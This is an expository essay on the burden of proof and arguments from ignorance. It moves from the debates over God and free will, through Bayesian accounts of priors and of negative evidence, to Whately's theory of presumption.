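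Some negatives are hard to prove because there is too much space to search or because the thing would leave no trace. Sometimes the person making the claim has made it hard to disprove. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined telling someone that he had a dragon in his garage, then explaining that it was invisible, floating and bodiless, and that its fire gave off no heat. Similarly, a person who says that the Crimean War was faked can say the same of every document that records it. Aijaz and colleagues would ask that person for reasons, because his reasons may advance the inquiry and an attempt to refute him almost certainly will not. This seems right, but it has nothing to do with who is affirming and who is denying, since the person being asked for reasons is denying that the war happened.

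Affirmative claims can be just as hard to prove as negative ones. Suppose an inventor patents a process for making a product, and a rival starts selling the same product. To win a lawsuit, the inventor would normally have to show that the rival used the patented process, but the rival makes the product out of sight in his own factory. The law can presume that the rival used the patented process until he shows that he used a different one, or it can give the inventor a right to obtain information from him. Both remedies respond to the inventor's difficulty in getting evidence, even though his claim is affirmative.

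### Declining to believe

The affirmative rule is more plausible when it protects people who only withhold judgement. If Ruth has given such a person reasons, he should say what he finds lacking in them, but he owes her little more than that.

How much evidence Colin needs for his own attitude depends on what the attitude is. A man who has never thought about the church needs none, but a man who has concluded that nobody can know what stood there does need some. "I just don't believe it" can also express very different degrees of confidence. Colin might say it whether he thought the chance of a temple was one in two or one in a thousand. If he thought it was one in a thousand, he would presumably bet heavily against the temple, and he needs evidence that it is improbable even if he never says that there was no temple.

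Criminal courts rely on the same distinction, since an acquittal is not a finding of innocence. Ross compares this to his plan to climb a dangerous mountain only if the chance of staying dry is above 90 per cent. If the chance is lower, he stays at home, but he need not expect rain, since the chance of rain may be only a little over 10 per cent.

Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, make a similar point about the presumption of innocence. They disagree with the philosopher Juha Räikkä, who says that it is reasonable to presume innocence to be true. Their example is Chris Fowlie, president of a New Zealand organisation that campaigns to reform marijuana laws. The police found marijuana in his pocket, but the judge held that the search was unreasonable, excluded the evidence and dismissed the charge. Nobody who read the ruling would conclude that he had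 not been carrying marijuana.

Some legal systems have gone further and given "not proved" a verdict of its own. For several hundred years Scottish juries could choose between "guilty", "not guilty" and "not proven", until the Scottish Parliament voted in 2025 to abolish "not proven". Both kinds of acquittal set the accused free, but Ross thinks that when a jury chose "not guilty" over "not proven", the public learned something about how weak the evidence was. He admits that this is his own reconstruction, because Scottish judges gave juries no guidance about when to use "not proven". Studies also suggest that some jurors chose it instead of convicting, perhaps as a compromise.

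In other countries the extra verdict has had legal consequences. Israeli courts can acquit someone "on the basis of doubt", which can reduce his right to compensation for false imprisonment. Until the late twentieth century, Italy had a third verdict that allowed officials to keep a criminal record of the acquitted person and could justify putting him under surveillance. Such verdicts give the accused a reason to prove his innocence, even though he doesn't have to prove it to avoid conviction. An ordinary acquittal can have a similar effect outside the law. Ross notes that a person acquitted of sexual misconduct may still lose a job in a school. If he wants the school to believe that he is innocent, and not just that the prosecution failed to prove its case, he will have to offer some evidence.

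### The existence of God

Philosophers have argued about the burden of denial mostly in connection with God. The most famous contribution is Bertrand Russell's teapot, from an essay he wrote in 1952 but never published. Russell imagined claiming that a china teapot, too small for any telescope to reveal, orbits the Sun between the Earth and Mars. Nobody could disprove this, but if he said that nobody was therefore entitled to doubt it, people would rightly think he was talking nonsense. He added that they would react differently if ancient books affirmed the teapot's existence and schools taught children about it every Sunday.

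In this passage Russell defends only doubt. He is attacking people who think a doctrine is safe as long as nobody can refute it, and he is right about them whether or not there is a God. He went further in 1958, when he wrote that he ought to call himself an agnostic but was for practical purposes an atheist, because he thought the Christian God just as unlikely as the teapot. That is a claim about how likely God is to exist, and the fact that nobody can disprove the teapot doesn't support it.

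Michael Scriven wrote in 1966 that nobody needs a proof of God's non-existence to justify atheism, and that "Atheism is obligatory in the absence of any evidence for God's existence". If atheism here means the belief that there is no God, Scriven needs a principle that takes us from having no evidence for a claim to believing it is false. That principle fails in general. Nobody has any evidence that Socrates had an even number of hairs on his head when he died, or that he had an odd number, so someone who followed the principle would have to believe that the number was neither even nor odd.

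Even if Scriven restricted the principle to claims that something exists, it would give strange results. People who have no evidence of intelligent life in the Andromeda galaxy do not seem obliged to believe that there is none, since from this distance they would have no evidence of it even if it existed. Copan reports in *The Presumptuousness of Atheism* that Scriven puts the lack of evidence for God on the same level as the lack of evidence for Santa Claus. But adults have plenty of evidence against Santa Claus, since they know who buys the presents.

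Alvin Plantinga objects that, as far as anyone knows, a teapot could get into orbit around the Sun only if some country with a space programme had put it there. No such country would waste its money that way, he says, and if one had, the news would have been full of it. He was perhaps too confident that nobody would spend money on such a thing, since an American company launched a sports car into orbit around the Sun in 2018. But the launch was widely reported, which supports the rest of his argument. People disbelieve in the teapot because they have good evidence against it, so the example cannot show that a mere lack of evidence justifies disbelief. Plantinga's objection seriously weakens Scriven's position and Russell's remark of 1958. It does not affect what Russell wrote in 1952, because people would still be entitled to doubt the teapot if they had no evidence about it.

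Peter van Inwagen calls Russell's teapot a fine piece of rhetoric whose logical form is unclear, and he thinks that any attempt to clarify it shows that the argument is far from cogent. This seems too harsh if the argument is only that people may doubt what they cannot disprove. But if it is supposed to show that there is no God, or probably none, it also needs the premise that the evidence about God is like the evidence about the teapot, and no theist will grant that. The biologist Richard Dawkins uses the teapot against agnostics who say that belief and disbelief in God deserve equal respect because science cannot settle the question. He replies that they would then have to say the same about the teapot. He is right that two claims can be equally impossible to disprove without being equally likely, but this does not establish how likely it is that God exists.

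Brian Garvey objected in 2010 that Russell's teapot is a poor analogy for God. Two people who disagree about the teapot disagree about one object and may agree about everything else, but a theist and an atheist disagree about why the universe exists and why it is the way it is. Garvey concludes that the atheist also holds a view about this, that the universe is as it is because of something other than God, or for no reason.

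Put like that, the extra commitment is trivial, because anyone who denies that one thing caused another has to accept that something else caused it or that nothing did. Garvey's point is stronger if it concerns the need for an explanation. Suppose Ruth says that a burglar has been in her house. If nothing is missing or broken, Colin can deny it without explaining anything. If there is glass on the floor and the silver has gone, he has to account for both. Theists think that the universe needs explaining in this way. An atheist who replies that it doesn't, or that something else explains it, has a position to argue for. Someone who simply finds the case for God unconvincing has no such obligation, since he has not denied that God made the universe.

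Antony Flew, in *The presumption of atheism*, argues that debate about God should begin from a presumption of atheism, with the burden of proof on the theist. He uses "atheist" to mean only someone who is not a theist, just as "amoral" means "not moral" rather than "wicked". He compares this presumption, which is a procedure for debate, to the presumption of innocence. A prosecutor can be privately certain that the accused is guilty and still accept that she has to prove it, and a theist can likewise follow Flew's procedure while believing in God.

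Copan objects that if every argument for God failed, this would not show that atheism was true, and he quotes the atheist Kai Nielsen in support. Copan is right, but this is no objection to Flew, who never said that it would. Many atheists who do say there is no God accept that they have to argue for it. James Rachels, for example, argued that the properties people ascribe to God are incompatible with one another, the same strategy Philonous used against matter.

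A more serious worry is whether Flew's procedure is neutral. Odoj (2014), in *Is “The Presumption of Atheism” in Fact a Neutral Procedure?*, questions the different demands that Flew makes of theists and atheists, and argues that how much evidence a person needs for a belief depends on that person's circumstances. A simpler problem is that somebody with no view about God is not a theist, so Flew can call him an atheist in the negative sense, but he does not believe that there is no God either, so a theist could equally call him a negative theist. If the debate starts from his position, both sides have to persuade him. Flew's presumption is reasonable as long as nobody thinks that it favours atheism in the ordinary sense of the word. Calling it a presumption of atheism makes that mistake easy, and the failure of the theist's arguments does not prove that there is no God.

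### Claims of impossibility

Flew's atheist differs from an agnostic in that he does not grant that the idea of God is coherent, so the theist has to start by showing that it is. Lycan's rule would put the burden on the atheist instead, because it treats whatever is not obviously impossible as possible by default.

In *Free Will and the Burden of Proof* (2003), Lycan applies the rule to free will. Determinism is roughly the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including every human choice. Compatibilists think people could have free will even if determinism were true, and incompatibilists disagree. Lycan observes that philosophers commonly expect compatibilists to explain how free will and determinism could both hold, but he thinks the burden falls on incompatibilists. According to *Prima-facie incompatibilities* (2006), a blog post by someone who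 attended one of his classes, he reasons that any two claims are compatible at first sight. They are incompatible only if there is a deductive argument from one to the denial of the other, so whoever says they are incompatible should produce that argument.

This has some force, because the definition of determinism does not mention freedom or responsibility, and it takes work to connect them. But the affirmative rule gives the opposite result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) explains the dispute in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things could have been. Compatibilists say that in some possible world determinism is true and somebody has free will. Incompatibilists say that there is no such world. If the burden falls on whoever says that something exists, it falls on the compatibilist. Someone who wants to assign burdens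 by the form of a claim would therefore need some other basis for choosing between the two rules.

Lycan's rule also has a problem with claims whose truth or falsity could not have been otherwise. For example, a three-hundred-digit number that nobody has tested is either necessarily prime or necessarily not prime, so it is impossible either for it to be prime or for it not to be. Because neither is obviously impossible, people could presume under Lycan's rule that both are possible, but one of these presumptions has to be false.

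The results are even odder for claims about God. Many theists hold that God exists necessarily if he exists at all. In the standard logic of possibility, it follows that if God is possible, God exists. Anyone who could believe by default that God is possible could therefore conclude, with almost no further argument, that he exists, and anyone who could believe by default that God might not exist could conclude just as easily that he doesn't. This is a strong reason to read Lycan's rule as assigning only a dialectical burden.

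Even so, it is unclear that the incompatibilist should always be the one to argue next. According to the blog post, Lycan also pointed out that incompatibilists have to establish a necessary truth. But in the standard logic, compatibilism is also a necessary truth if it is true. The difference is that the compatibilist needs only one clear example of a free choice in a deterministic world, while the incompatibilist has to rule out every possible example. That could be a reason to ask the compatibilist for her example.

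Kadri Vihvelin defends a division of labour close to Lycan's. She thinks that both sides must show that free will is possible, and that incompatibilists must also show that no deterministic world contains it. Once free will is shown to be possible, the compatibilist only has to show that the incompatibilist's arguments fail. *Whose argumentative burden, which incompatibilist arguments?* rejects this assessment, which does seem to have a gap. Some philosophers think that creatures like us could not have free will whether or not determinism is true. Suppose a compatibilist refutes them and also refutes every argument for incompatibilism. She has shown that free will is possible and that nobody has proved that determinism excludes it, but she has not yet given a reason to believe her own view, that free will and determinism can exist together.

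Bergmann (2022), in *Concerns about Lycan's commonsensism*, wholeheartedly agrees with Lycan that common sense deserves great weight, but disagrees with him about the burden of proof. He argues that people who start from common sense can plausibly place the burden on compatibilists. Many people, when they first hear about determinism, do take it to mean that their choices make no difference.

Who is right about this matters little in practice, because incompatibilists have already given the kind of argument that Lycan asks for. Van Inwagen, the critic of the teapot, is the best-known defender of the Consequence argument. If determinism is true, everything people do follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world before they were born. Nobody has any choice about the laws or the distant past, so nobody has any choice about what follows from them, including everything people do.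 Many compatibilists reject the last step, and they may be right to, but they have to say what is wrong with it and can't just reply that compatibilism is the default.

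## Prior probability as the basis of the burden

Most people would want evidence from someone who says she has seen a unicorn, because her claim is very unlikely given what people already know. On one view, this low probability puts the burden of proof on her. Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, draw on a 1970 paper by R. Brown, who held that people who tell an opponent to prove his case are claiming that their own position is more plausible at the outset. "You bear the burden of proof" then means "your claim has the lower prior probability". A claim's prior probability is the probability people give it before they count the evidence under discussion. Pigliucci and Boudry apply this view only where wrongly accepting the claim would be as bad as wrongly rejecting it.

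The proposal explains why the affirmative rule often gives the right result. People who believe in alien visits or psychic forces are usually affirming that something exists, and their claims are usually the improbable ones. When the improbable claim is a denial, the burden falls on the denier. Pigliucci and Boudry give the example of Zyklon B, the poison gas used in the Nazi camps. Historians no longer have to show that the Nazis used it, and anyone who denies this has to explain the evidence.

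Basing the burden of proof on prior probability is compatible with Aijaz and colleagues' view that believers and disbelievers need evidence of the same quality, because a prior probability already reflects the evidence that people gathered earlier. Someone who denies that there are unicorns has good evidence before the conversation starts, so someone who says she saw one needs more new evidence to reach the same standard.

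### How much evidence an unlikely claim needs

Bayes' rule gives the amount of evidence an unlikely claim needs. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 1% is odds of 1 to 99, and a probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds after counting the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning* (Stephens, 2011) derives the more familiar version of Bayes' theorem from the definition of conditional probability. In that version, P(H|E), the probability of claim H given evidence E, equals P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E). Dividing this equation by the same equation for not-H cancels P(E)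 and gives the odds form.

Suppose a diamond is in one of a hundred identical boxes, and Ruth says it is in box 27. Her claim has a prior probability of 1%. She holds a detector over the box and it beeps. The detector beeps over 80% of boxes with a diamond in them and 4% of boxes without one, so the beep is 20 times more likely if she is right. The odds that she is right rise from 1:99 to 20:99, which is a probability of about 17%. The probability is no higher because the detector would probably also have beeped over about four of the other 99 boxes if she had tried it on them.

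So she has given some evidence, but she is still probably wrong. To make her claim as likely as not, she would have needed evidence 99 times more likely if the diamond was in box 27 than if it wasn't. To make it 95% likely, the evidence would have had to be nearly 1,900 times more likely. Carl Sagan's maxim "Extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" is right in that the lower a claim's prior probability, the higher the likelihood ratio it needs to reach any given probability.

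However, ordinary evidence can be enough to support a very improbable claim. Suppose a newspaper reports the winning number in a lottery with ten million possible numbers. The prior probability that this number won was one in ten million, yet readers can reasonably believe it because of one line of print. If the paper prints a wrong number 1% of the time, the chance that it would print this particular number by mistake is only about one in a billion. The report is therefore nearly a billion times more likely if the number won than if it didn't, and readers can be about 99% sure of it. A friend's claim to have bought the winning ticket is less credible, because people sometimes say that as a joke. If one loser in ten thousand would say it, the chance that the friend has won is only about one in a thousand.

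The maxim also does not justify refusing to look at evidence. A sceptic who gives a claim a prior probability of zero cannot consistently ask anyone to prove it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Pigliucci and Boudry warn fellow sceptics against this. They think, for example, that there may be enough evidence of acupuncture's limited efficacy for sceptics to reconsider rejecting it outright, even though the theory behind it remains very implausible.

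### When each side thinks the other's claim is unlikely

Everyone can agree on a prior probability of 1% for one box in a hundred, but it is harder to agree on one for the temple under the village church. Suppose Colin gives the temple a 1% chance and Ruth gives it 50%. A gravedigger then turns up part of a Roman altar in the churchyard, and both agree that such a find is 20 times likelier if there was a temple. Colin goes from 1% to about 17%, as in the case of the box. Ruth's odds go from 1 to 1 to 20 to 1, or about 95%. Neither has made a mistake, but Colin still thinks there was probably no temple and that Ruth needs more evidence, while Ruth thinks it is now up to Colin to explain the altar. If the burden falls on the less probable claim, each can sincerely say that it falls on the other.

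A participant in an online discussion of the burden of proof imagined two philosophers disagreeing over who bears it in a debate about consciousness. The first says that if consciousness is reducible to something physical, several wildly counterintuitive things follow. For example, a room in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word, would itself be thinking. So people who believe consciousness is reducible bear the burden. The second replies that irreducible consciousness would go against everything that science has discovered about the universe, so people who believe it is irreducible bear the burden. The participant concluded that both philosophers were using "burden of proof" as a rough substitute for "lower prior probability", and that people whose priors differ will reach a stalemate.

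Another participant then questioned one supposed consequence of the reduction, that a scientist who had never seen red could know what it is like to see it. This was more helpful than either philosopher's move, because the first philosopher's prior depended on a list of strange consequences, which people can examine one at a time.

A writer on another forum has proposed replacing "the burden of proof is on you" with "my prior is this, and here's why". The writer's main complaint is that talk of burdens stops conversations by implying that one side has nothing to do. It can also hide an assumption. Someone who says that supporters of vaccination bear the burden, because it is unusual to put something in your body, assumes that vaccines belong with everything else people might put in their bodies. An opponent might compare vaccines with medicines that have passed clinical trials, and would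 start from a very different probability.

One reader objected that a person who claims to have seen a unicorn could simply say that his prior for unicorns is high, making both beliefs seem equally valid. This is a fair objection to people who only state a number, but the proposal also requires them to give reasons for their prior, which the other side can dispute.

A court would still need burdens, because it has to reach a decision. But Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, point out that the aim of a critical discussion is often just to raise or lower someone's confidence in a claim. Ruth's altar raised Colin's confidence from 1% to 17%, which is a considerable success if she wanted to change his mind, but a failure if the only question is whether she has met her burden.

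### Settling a disagreement about priors

Sometimes people can look up a frequency. If archaeologists had dug under two hundred English churches and found temples under four of them, Ruth and Colin could both start from 2%. They might still disagree about whether to count all churches or only those near Roman towns, but that is a much narrower disagreement. Pigliucci and Boudry note that such objective priors exist for some problems, such as estimating how common a gene variant is in a population, but rarely for claims on the borders of science.

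Where there are no frequencies, one can treat every possibility as equally likely, but the resulting probability depends on how one lists the possibilities. *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) illustrates this with an urn of white and coloured balls in unknown proportions, where half the coloured balls are red and half are blue. The chance of drawing a white ball is one half if the possibilities are "white" and "coloured", but one third if they are "white", "red" and "blue". Similarly, Ruth could say that there either was a temple or there wasn't, so the chance is 50%, and Colin could reduce it to 25% by listing a temple, a bathhouse, a barn and an empty field.

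Hahn and Oaksford reply that the choice need not matter for long, because anyone who keeps drawing balls will get closer to the true proportion from either starting point. The same could happen in the churchyard. If the gravedigger made two more finds as telling as the altar, and independent of it and of each other, Colin would go to 80% after the first and 99% after the second, and Ruth would be even surer. Two more pieces of the same altar would add very little evidence. In the dispute about consciousness, nobody can keep collecting evidence the way one can keep drawing balls. Hahn and Oaksford accept that many everyday arguments never have enough evidence to bring people to agreement, and they think the Bayesian approach is better for allowing legitimate disagreement in such cases.

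People with different priors can agree about how strong a piece of evidence is, as Ruth and Colin did about the altar. By Hahn and Oaksford's reasoning, if they had disagreed about that too, they must have differed about something besides the prior. Perhaps Colin thinks medieval builders carted the stone in from a town ten miles away, which they could investigate. Or perhaps they mean different things by a temple. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic*, if two scientists have made all their background assumptions explicit and still disagree significantly about how likely a hypothesis makes the evidence, they must understand the hypothesis differently. Ruth may be thinking of a small shrine, to which Colin might well give a probability above 1%, while he is thinking of a building with columns.

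A disagreement about priors can also be a disagreement about older evidence. Pigliucci and Boudry imagine a ufologist who has heard so many reports of UFOs that he thinks any unexplained sighting probably has an extraterrestrial origin. They reject this prior as too subjective and want priors to come from the agreement of relevant experts, which is a form of evidence with its own difficulties. But one can also criticize his prior without appealing to experts. People mistake planets, aircraft and balloons for spaceships, so there would be many reports even if no alien had ever come here. The reports are only slightly more likely if aliens do visit, so they should have raised his prior only slightly. The same is true of the sightings that investigators fail to explain, which Pigliucci and Boudry put at 10% or less. Investigators have limited time and information, so they would leave some cases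 unsolved whether or not there were aliens.

This suggests that "the burden is on you" is at best a summary of a longer argument about the evidence. The summary is useful when the parties share most of their background knowledge, which is why people can reject unicorns without hearing the full case against them. It cannot settle a dispute between parties who don't, such as the two philosophers, because they are disputing the longer argument itself.

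### Looking and finding nothing

The argument from ignorance about Walton's suspected spy was reasonable because the FBI had looked thoroughly. Bayes' rule shows how much the thoroughness matters.

Suppose that archaeologists survey the ground beneath the church with radar. If there are remains of a temple, the radar detects them 90% of the time, and it never gives a false positive. The survey finds nothing. The chance of that result was 10% if there was a temple and 100% if there was not, so the odds on the temple fall to a tenth of what they were. Starting from 50%, Ruth should go down to about 9%. If instead the radar reaches only one metre down, and any Roman remains would be at least three metres down, the survey would find nothing whether or not there was a temple. The likelihood ratio is then 1, and Ruth should stay at 50%.

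If a search never gives false alarms, finding nothing multiplies the odds that the target is there by the chance that the search would have missed it. A search that finds its target half the time halves the odds, and one that finds it 99% of the time divides them by a hundred. False alarms make finding nothing weaker evidence of absence, because they make that result less likely at an empty site. For example, if a detector goes off at 90% of temple sites and 90% of empty sites, its failure to go off is no evidence either way.

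Stephens uses the same reasoning against the slogan "the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", which Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, invoked about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. If inspectors were more likely to find suspicious buildings when there were weapons than when there weren't, then looking and finding none was evidence against the weapons. Stephens adds that this evidence may have been weak and that other evidence could outweigh it. Not finding any buildings is evidence only if the inspectors looked. Someone who never goes outside to check for bear tracks learns nothing about bears from not having seen any, and neither does someone who checks but knows that a friend staying in the cabin always covers them up.

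As evidence, missing fossils fall between the two radar surveys in strength. Creationists point to missing intermediate forms, but geologists have independent reasons to expect many gaps in the fossil record. If a species had only a 1% chance of leaving a fossil that anyone has found, the lack of one multiplies the odds that it existed by 0.99. By contrast, a large alien spacecraft that landed on Earth would probably have left good photographs or physical traces by now. Ufologists can explain the lack of them by saying that governments have covered everything up. This makes the missing evidence less surprising, but "aliens visit and governments hide every trace" cannot be more probable than "aliens visit."

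Some people have even treated missing evidence as proof of what they were looking for. In February 1942, when the United States was about to intern its Japanese-American population, a questioner at a congressional hearing pointed out that Japanese Americans had committed no sabotage. Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, answered that this was "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the website Read the Sequences, discusses his answer. If sabotage would have been evidence of a secret plot, then its absence had to be at least slight evidence against one.

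In another essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky calls the general rule conservation of expected evidence. The average of the probabilities a person might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the probability she starts with. Before the first radar survey, Ruth has a 45% chance of seeing remains and becoming certain, and a 55% chance of seeing nothing and dropping to about 9%. The weighted average is 50%, which is where she began. So nobody can plan a search that will raise their confidence whatever it finds.

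### Demanding evidence that nobody could have

Yudkowsky applied this reasoning to demands for one particular proof in *You're Entitled to Arguments, But Not (That Particular) Proof*. His example is a person who rejects evolution because nobody has ever watched apes evolve into humans. A video of this would be excellent evidence for evolution, but *Demands for Particular Proof Appendices* explains why the lack of one is not even weak evidence against it. If we had a camera that could film the distant past, we would expect it to show human evolution if the theory were true, and the lack of a film would count heavily against the theory. We know that we have no such camera, so there would be no film whether or not the theory is true. Given that, the missing film is not evidence either way, as with the radar that could not reach the Roman remains.

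Yudkowsky makes the same argument about cryonics, the practice of preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology will revive them. Critics say they will believe in it when they see someone revived. He answers that supporters could not revive anyone yet even if they are right about the future, so critics should assess the available evidence, such as how well the procedure preserves the brain.

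This is correct about the missing revival, but it helps the case for cryonics less than the case for evolution, which has an enormous amount of other evidence behind it. If cryonics starts with a low probability, pointing out that one kind of evidence is impossible to get doesn't change that probability. He also uses the argument to defend molecular nanotechnology, machines that would build things atom by atom, against people who want to see a working nanomachine first. Here the comparison with the time camera is weaker. The lack of time cameras has no bearing on whether humans evolved, but if people have been trying to build nanomachines for decades without success, that is some evidence that the machines are harder to build than supporters expected, and it gets stronger the longer they fail.

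Asking for particular evidence can still be useful. One reader of Yudkowsky's appendices likes to ask opponents what would convince them, because the answer often shows that they have misunderstood the theory. For example, some critics of evolution want to see a dog give birth to a cat, which would contradict the theory.

### How people judge arguments from ignorance

Oaksford and Hahn (2004) argued in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* that the textbook examples of this fallacy are weak rather than unsound. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) then tested whether people judge such arguments roughly as Bayes' rule recommends.

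Under this rule, finding something will often be more convincing than finding nothing. Suppose that a drug has a 50% chance of being toxic, and that a test detects 70% of toxic drugs and correctly clears 95% of safe ones. A positive result makes it about 93% likely that the drug is toxic, while a negative result makes it only 76% likely that the drug is safe. Hahn and colleagues say that many real clinical and psychological tests are also better at clearing than at detecting.

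In their first experiment, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues on four topics, such as whether privatising public transport is beneficial. In each dialogue, one character gave another a reason to be surer of a conclusion, which was either positive or negative. The reason came from either a research body or passers-by in a television street interview, and the listener started out either "fairly convinced" or only "sort of" believing. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how convinced the listener should now be.

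| What varied | Mean rating | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | positive: 4.53 | negative: 4.27 |
| Source | more reliable: 5.58 | less reliable: 3.21 |
| Listener's prior belief | stronger: 4.47 | weaker: 4.32 |

All three differences were statistically significant and in the predicted direction, but only the effect of the source was large. Prior belief changed ratings by 0.15 points on an eleven-point scale, perhaps because "fairly convinced" and "sort of" believing are not very far apart. Oddly, listeners who were already fairly convinced and had just heard another reason received an average rating below the middle of the scale. Some participants may have rated the new argument without considering what the listener already believed. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people care about the quality of negative evidence, but much weaker evidence that they combine it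 with a prior.

The second experiment dealt with arguments that something exists because there is no evidence against it, such as "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't". These can be reasonable too. If a colleague called Smith hasn't declined an invitation to the staff picnic, that means little when nobody has replied, but if everyone has replied, it means he is coming.

Hahn and colleagues gave 72 undergraduates arguments about a library catalogue, hospital notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. Each topic had four versions, and each student saw one version per topic. In the newspaper case, an article either said or did not say that a secret treaty existed, or that it did not exist, and the argument drew a conclusion from this. Direct positive evidence was more convincing than either kind of negative evidence on all four topics. Arguments of the ghost type,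 which conclude that something is so because a source doesn't deny it, averaged 3.36 out of 10. This was significantly above zero, but that is a weak test because ratings couldn't go below zero. The library result is more impressive, because the ghost type scored 6.16 there, while concluding that something was not so because the catalogue didn't affirm it scored 4.0. The ghost type did worse than the other negative argument on two other topics, and there was no significant difference on the newspaper topic. People were evidently responding to what they knew about catalogues and timetables as well as to the form of the argument.

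Some textbooks say that the argument about ghosts is a fallacy because it illegitimately shifts the burden of proof. Hahn and colleagues reply that this labels the argument's weakness without explaining it. If negative evidence were a good reason to believe in ghosts, someone who cited it would have given a reason without shifting the burden. They think the argument is weak because we have no good test for detecting ghosts and because ghosts are unlikely to begin with. Senator Joseph McCarthy's remark that there was nothing in a person's file "to disprove Communist connections" fails for a similar reason, since innocent people's files would rarely contain such evidence. A biologist uses the same form of argument when she assumes that a newly discovered species uses DNA because nothing suggests otherwise. Pigliucci and Boudry find her argument eminently reasonable. It differs from the other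 two because its conclusion was very probable before she looked.

This explains why the argument about ghosts should not persuade anyone, but shifting the burden can be a fault even when the claim is probable. Suppose the visitor asks Ruth how she knows that the last bus leaves at six, and she answers, "Can you prove it doesn't?" She has lived in the village for years and is very likely right. He should probably plan to catch that bus, but he can still reasonably complain that she didn't answer his question.

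## The presumption in favour of accepted views

When Colin first asked Ruth for proof of the temple, she answered that everyone in the village had always known about it. If the burden falls on the less probable claim, her answer matters only so far as the villagers' belief makes a temple more likely. Whately, an Oxford logician and clergyman, wrote in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828) that an accepted view can put the burden on its critics even if it is no more probable than their own view.

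Richard Whately defines a presumption in favour of a view as "such a pre-occupation of the ground" that the view must stand until someone gives a sufficient reason against it. He distinguishes this from "a preponderance of probability" in the view's favour. He took his model from the law, where presuming a prisoner innocent means only that the accusers have to make their case. The court does not take the prisoner's innocence for granted, since it would then have to let him go at once, nor does it assume that most people who stand trial are innocent. Similarly, someone who possesses a field may keep it until another person establishes a claim to it, however doubtful the possessor's own title is.

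Whately advised speakers to work out at the start which side has the presumption, and to remind the audience of it. He compared a speaker who gives up this advantage to troops who can hold a fortress against any attack but may lose if they march out to fight in the open. In his view, a man accused without evidence should deny the charge and defy his accuser to prove it. If the man instead collects every circumstance that points to his innocence, he will probably fail to prove it. He may even make people suspicious, because they will forget that his accuser has offered no evidence.

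Hansen (2006), in *Whately on Arguments Involving Authority*, finds seven presumptions in Whately's text. Six favour innocence, possession, existing institutions, the harmlessness of books, the opinions of people with authority, and prevailing opinion, and the seventh is against any change. Whately's claim that presumptions have nothing to do with probability fits some of these much better than others. Courts protect possession partly to stop people seizing each other's land, and that reason holds even if many possessors have bad titles. But it is hard to see why anyone should presume in favour of a physician's opinion about a disease unless physicians are more likely than other people to be right.

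Whately presumes in favour of existing institutions because change is not good in itself, so whoever demands a change should show cause for it. The critic must show that something better is possible, not just that the present arrangement is inconvenient. He presumes in favour of prevailing opinions because nobody can expect people to give up a belief without a reason. He called a claim that goes against prevailing opinion a paradox, but not as an insult. He thought a true paradox was more important than other truths because people had not yet accepted it.

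Neither reason fully supports his conclusion. Keeping an institution is not good in itself either. The usual reason to keep one is that changing it takes money or effort and may have unforeseen effects. That matters for a constitution or a railway timetable, but it has little to do with what stood under a church. And his reason for favouring prevailing opinions applies equally well to unpopular ones, since nobody can expect Colin to give up *his* belief until he has some reason to. So both Colin and the villagers may keep their beliefs, and it remains unclear why Colin should have to argue first.

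### Whately's defence of his Church

Whately used his scheme mostly to defend Christianity and the Church of England. When Jesus first claimed to be the promised deliverer, the presumption was against him, and he had to give people reasons to believe him. By the nineteenth century, Whately thought, the burden had passed to those who denied that Christianity had a divine origin. They had to suggest a conceivable way people could have established it without miracles, though they did not have to prove how it had actually begun.

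Whately divided the burden of proof over the Reformation in the same way. The reformers had to justify everything they changed but nothing they kept. They kept infant baptism, so anyone who said that the early Church had not practised it had to show when it began. They also kept bishops, and Whately thought the Elizabethan theologian Richard Hooker had given up an advantage by trying to prove that government by bishops went back to the apostles. Bishops had existed for so long, he argued, that until somebody identified a later origin, people could fairly suppose there had been bishops from the beginning.

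This last step conflicts with Whately's own definition. The long history of bishops may be a reason to keep them until someone offers an argument against them. But if a presumption does not make a claim more probable, it is not evidence of what the apostles did. Ruth makes the same mistake if she thinks an old belief in the temple can replace evidence about what the Romans built.

Walker, in *Whately on Presumption and Burden of Proof*, argues that Whately's whole system looks like an arbitrary construction for justifying his religious beliefs. Walker's best evidence is how Whately treats Roman Catholic doctrines such as Purgatory, which rest on the tradition of the Church. Many theologians had accepted tradition as an authority since the seventh century, so one would expect Whately to put the burden on its critics, as he did with infant baptism. Instead he introduces another presumption,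 that Scripture will plainly state whatever is essential to Christianity, and concludes that anyone who adds an article of faith has to prove it. Walker points out that neither Christ nor the apostles commanded infant baptism, so by this rule Whately would have had to defend infant baptism too.

Whately could reply that the Church of England had already given up Purgatory, so the doctrine would be new to its members. But he also says that a member of any Church may presume in favour of that Church. A Roman Catholic could then presume in favour of Purgatory, yet Whately still puts the burden of proof on him.

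Whately's motives are hard to prove, and the inconsistency would be a problem even if they were pure. His presumptions often conflict, and he has no rule for ranking them. He more or less admits this when he discusses someone who wants to abolish a restriction. Her opponents can claim a presumption against change, but she can answer that every restriction is an evil in itself, so they must show that this one is necessary. A resourceful speaker can nearly always find some presumption on his own side.

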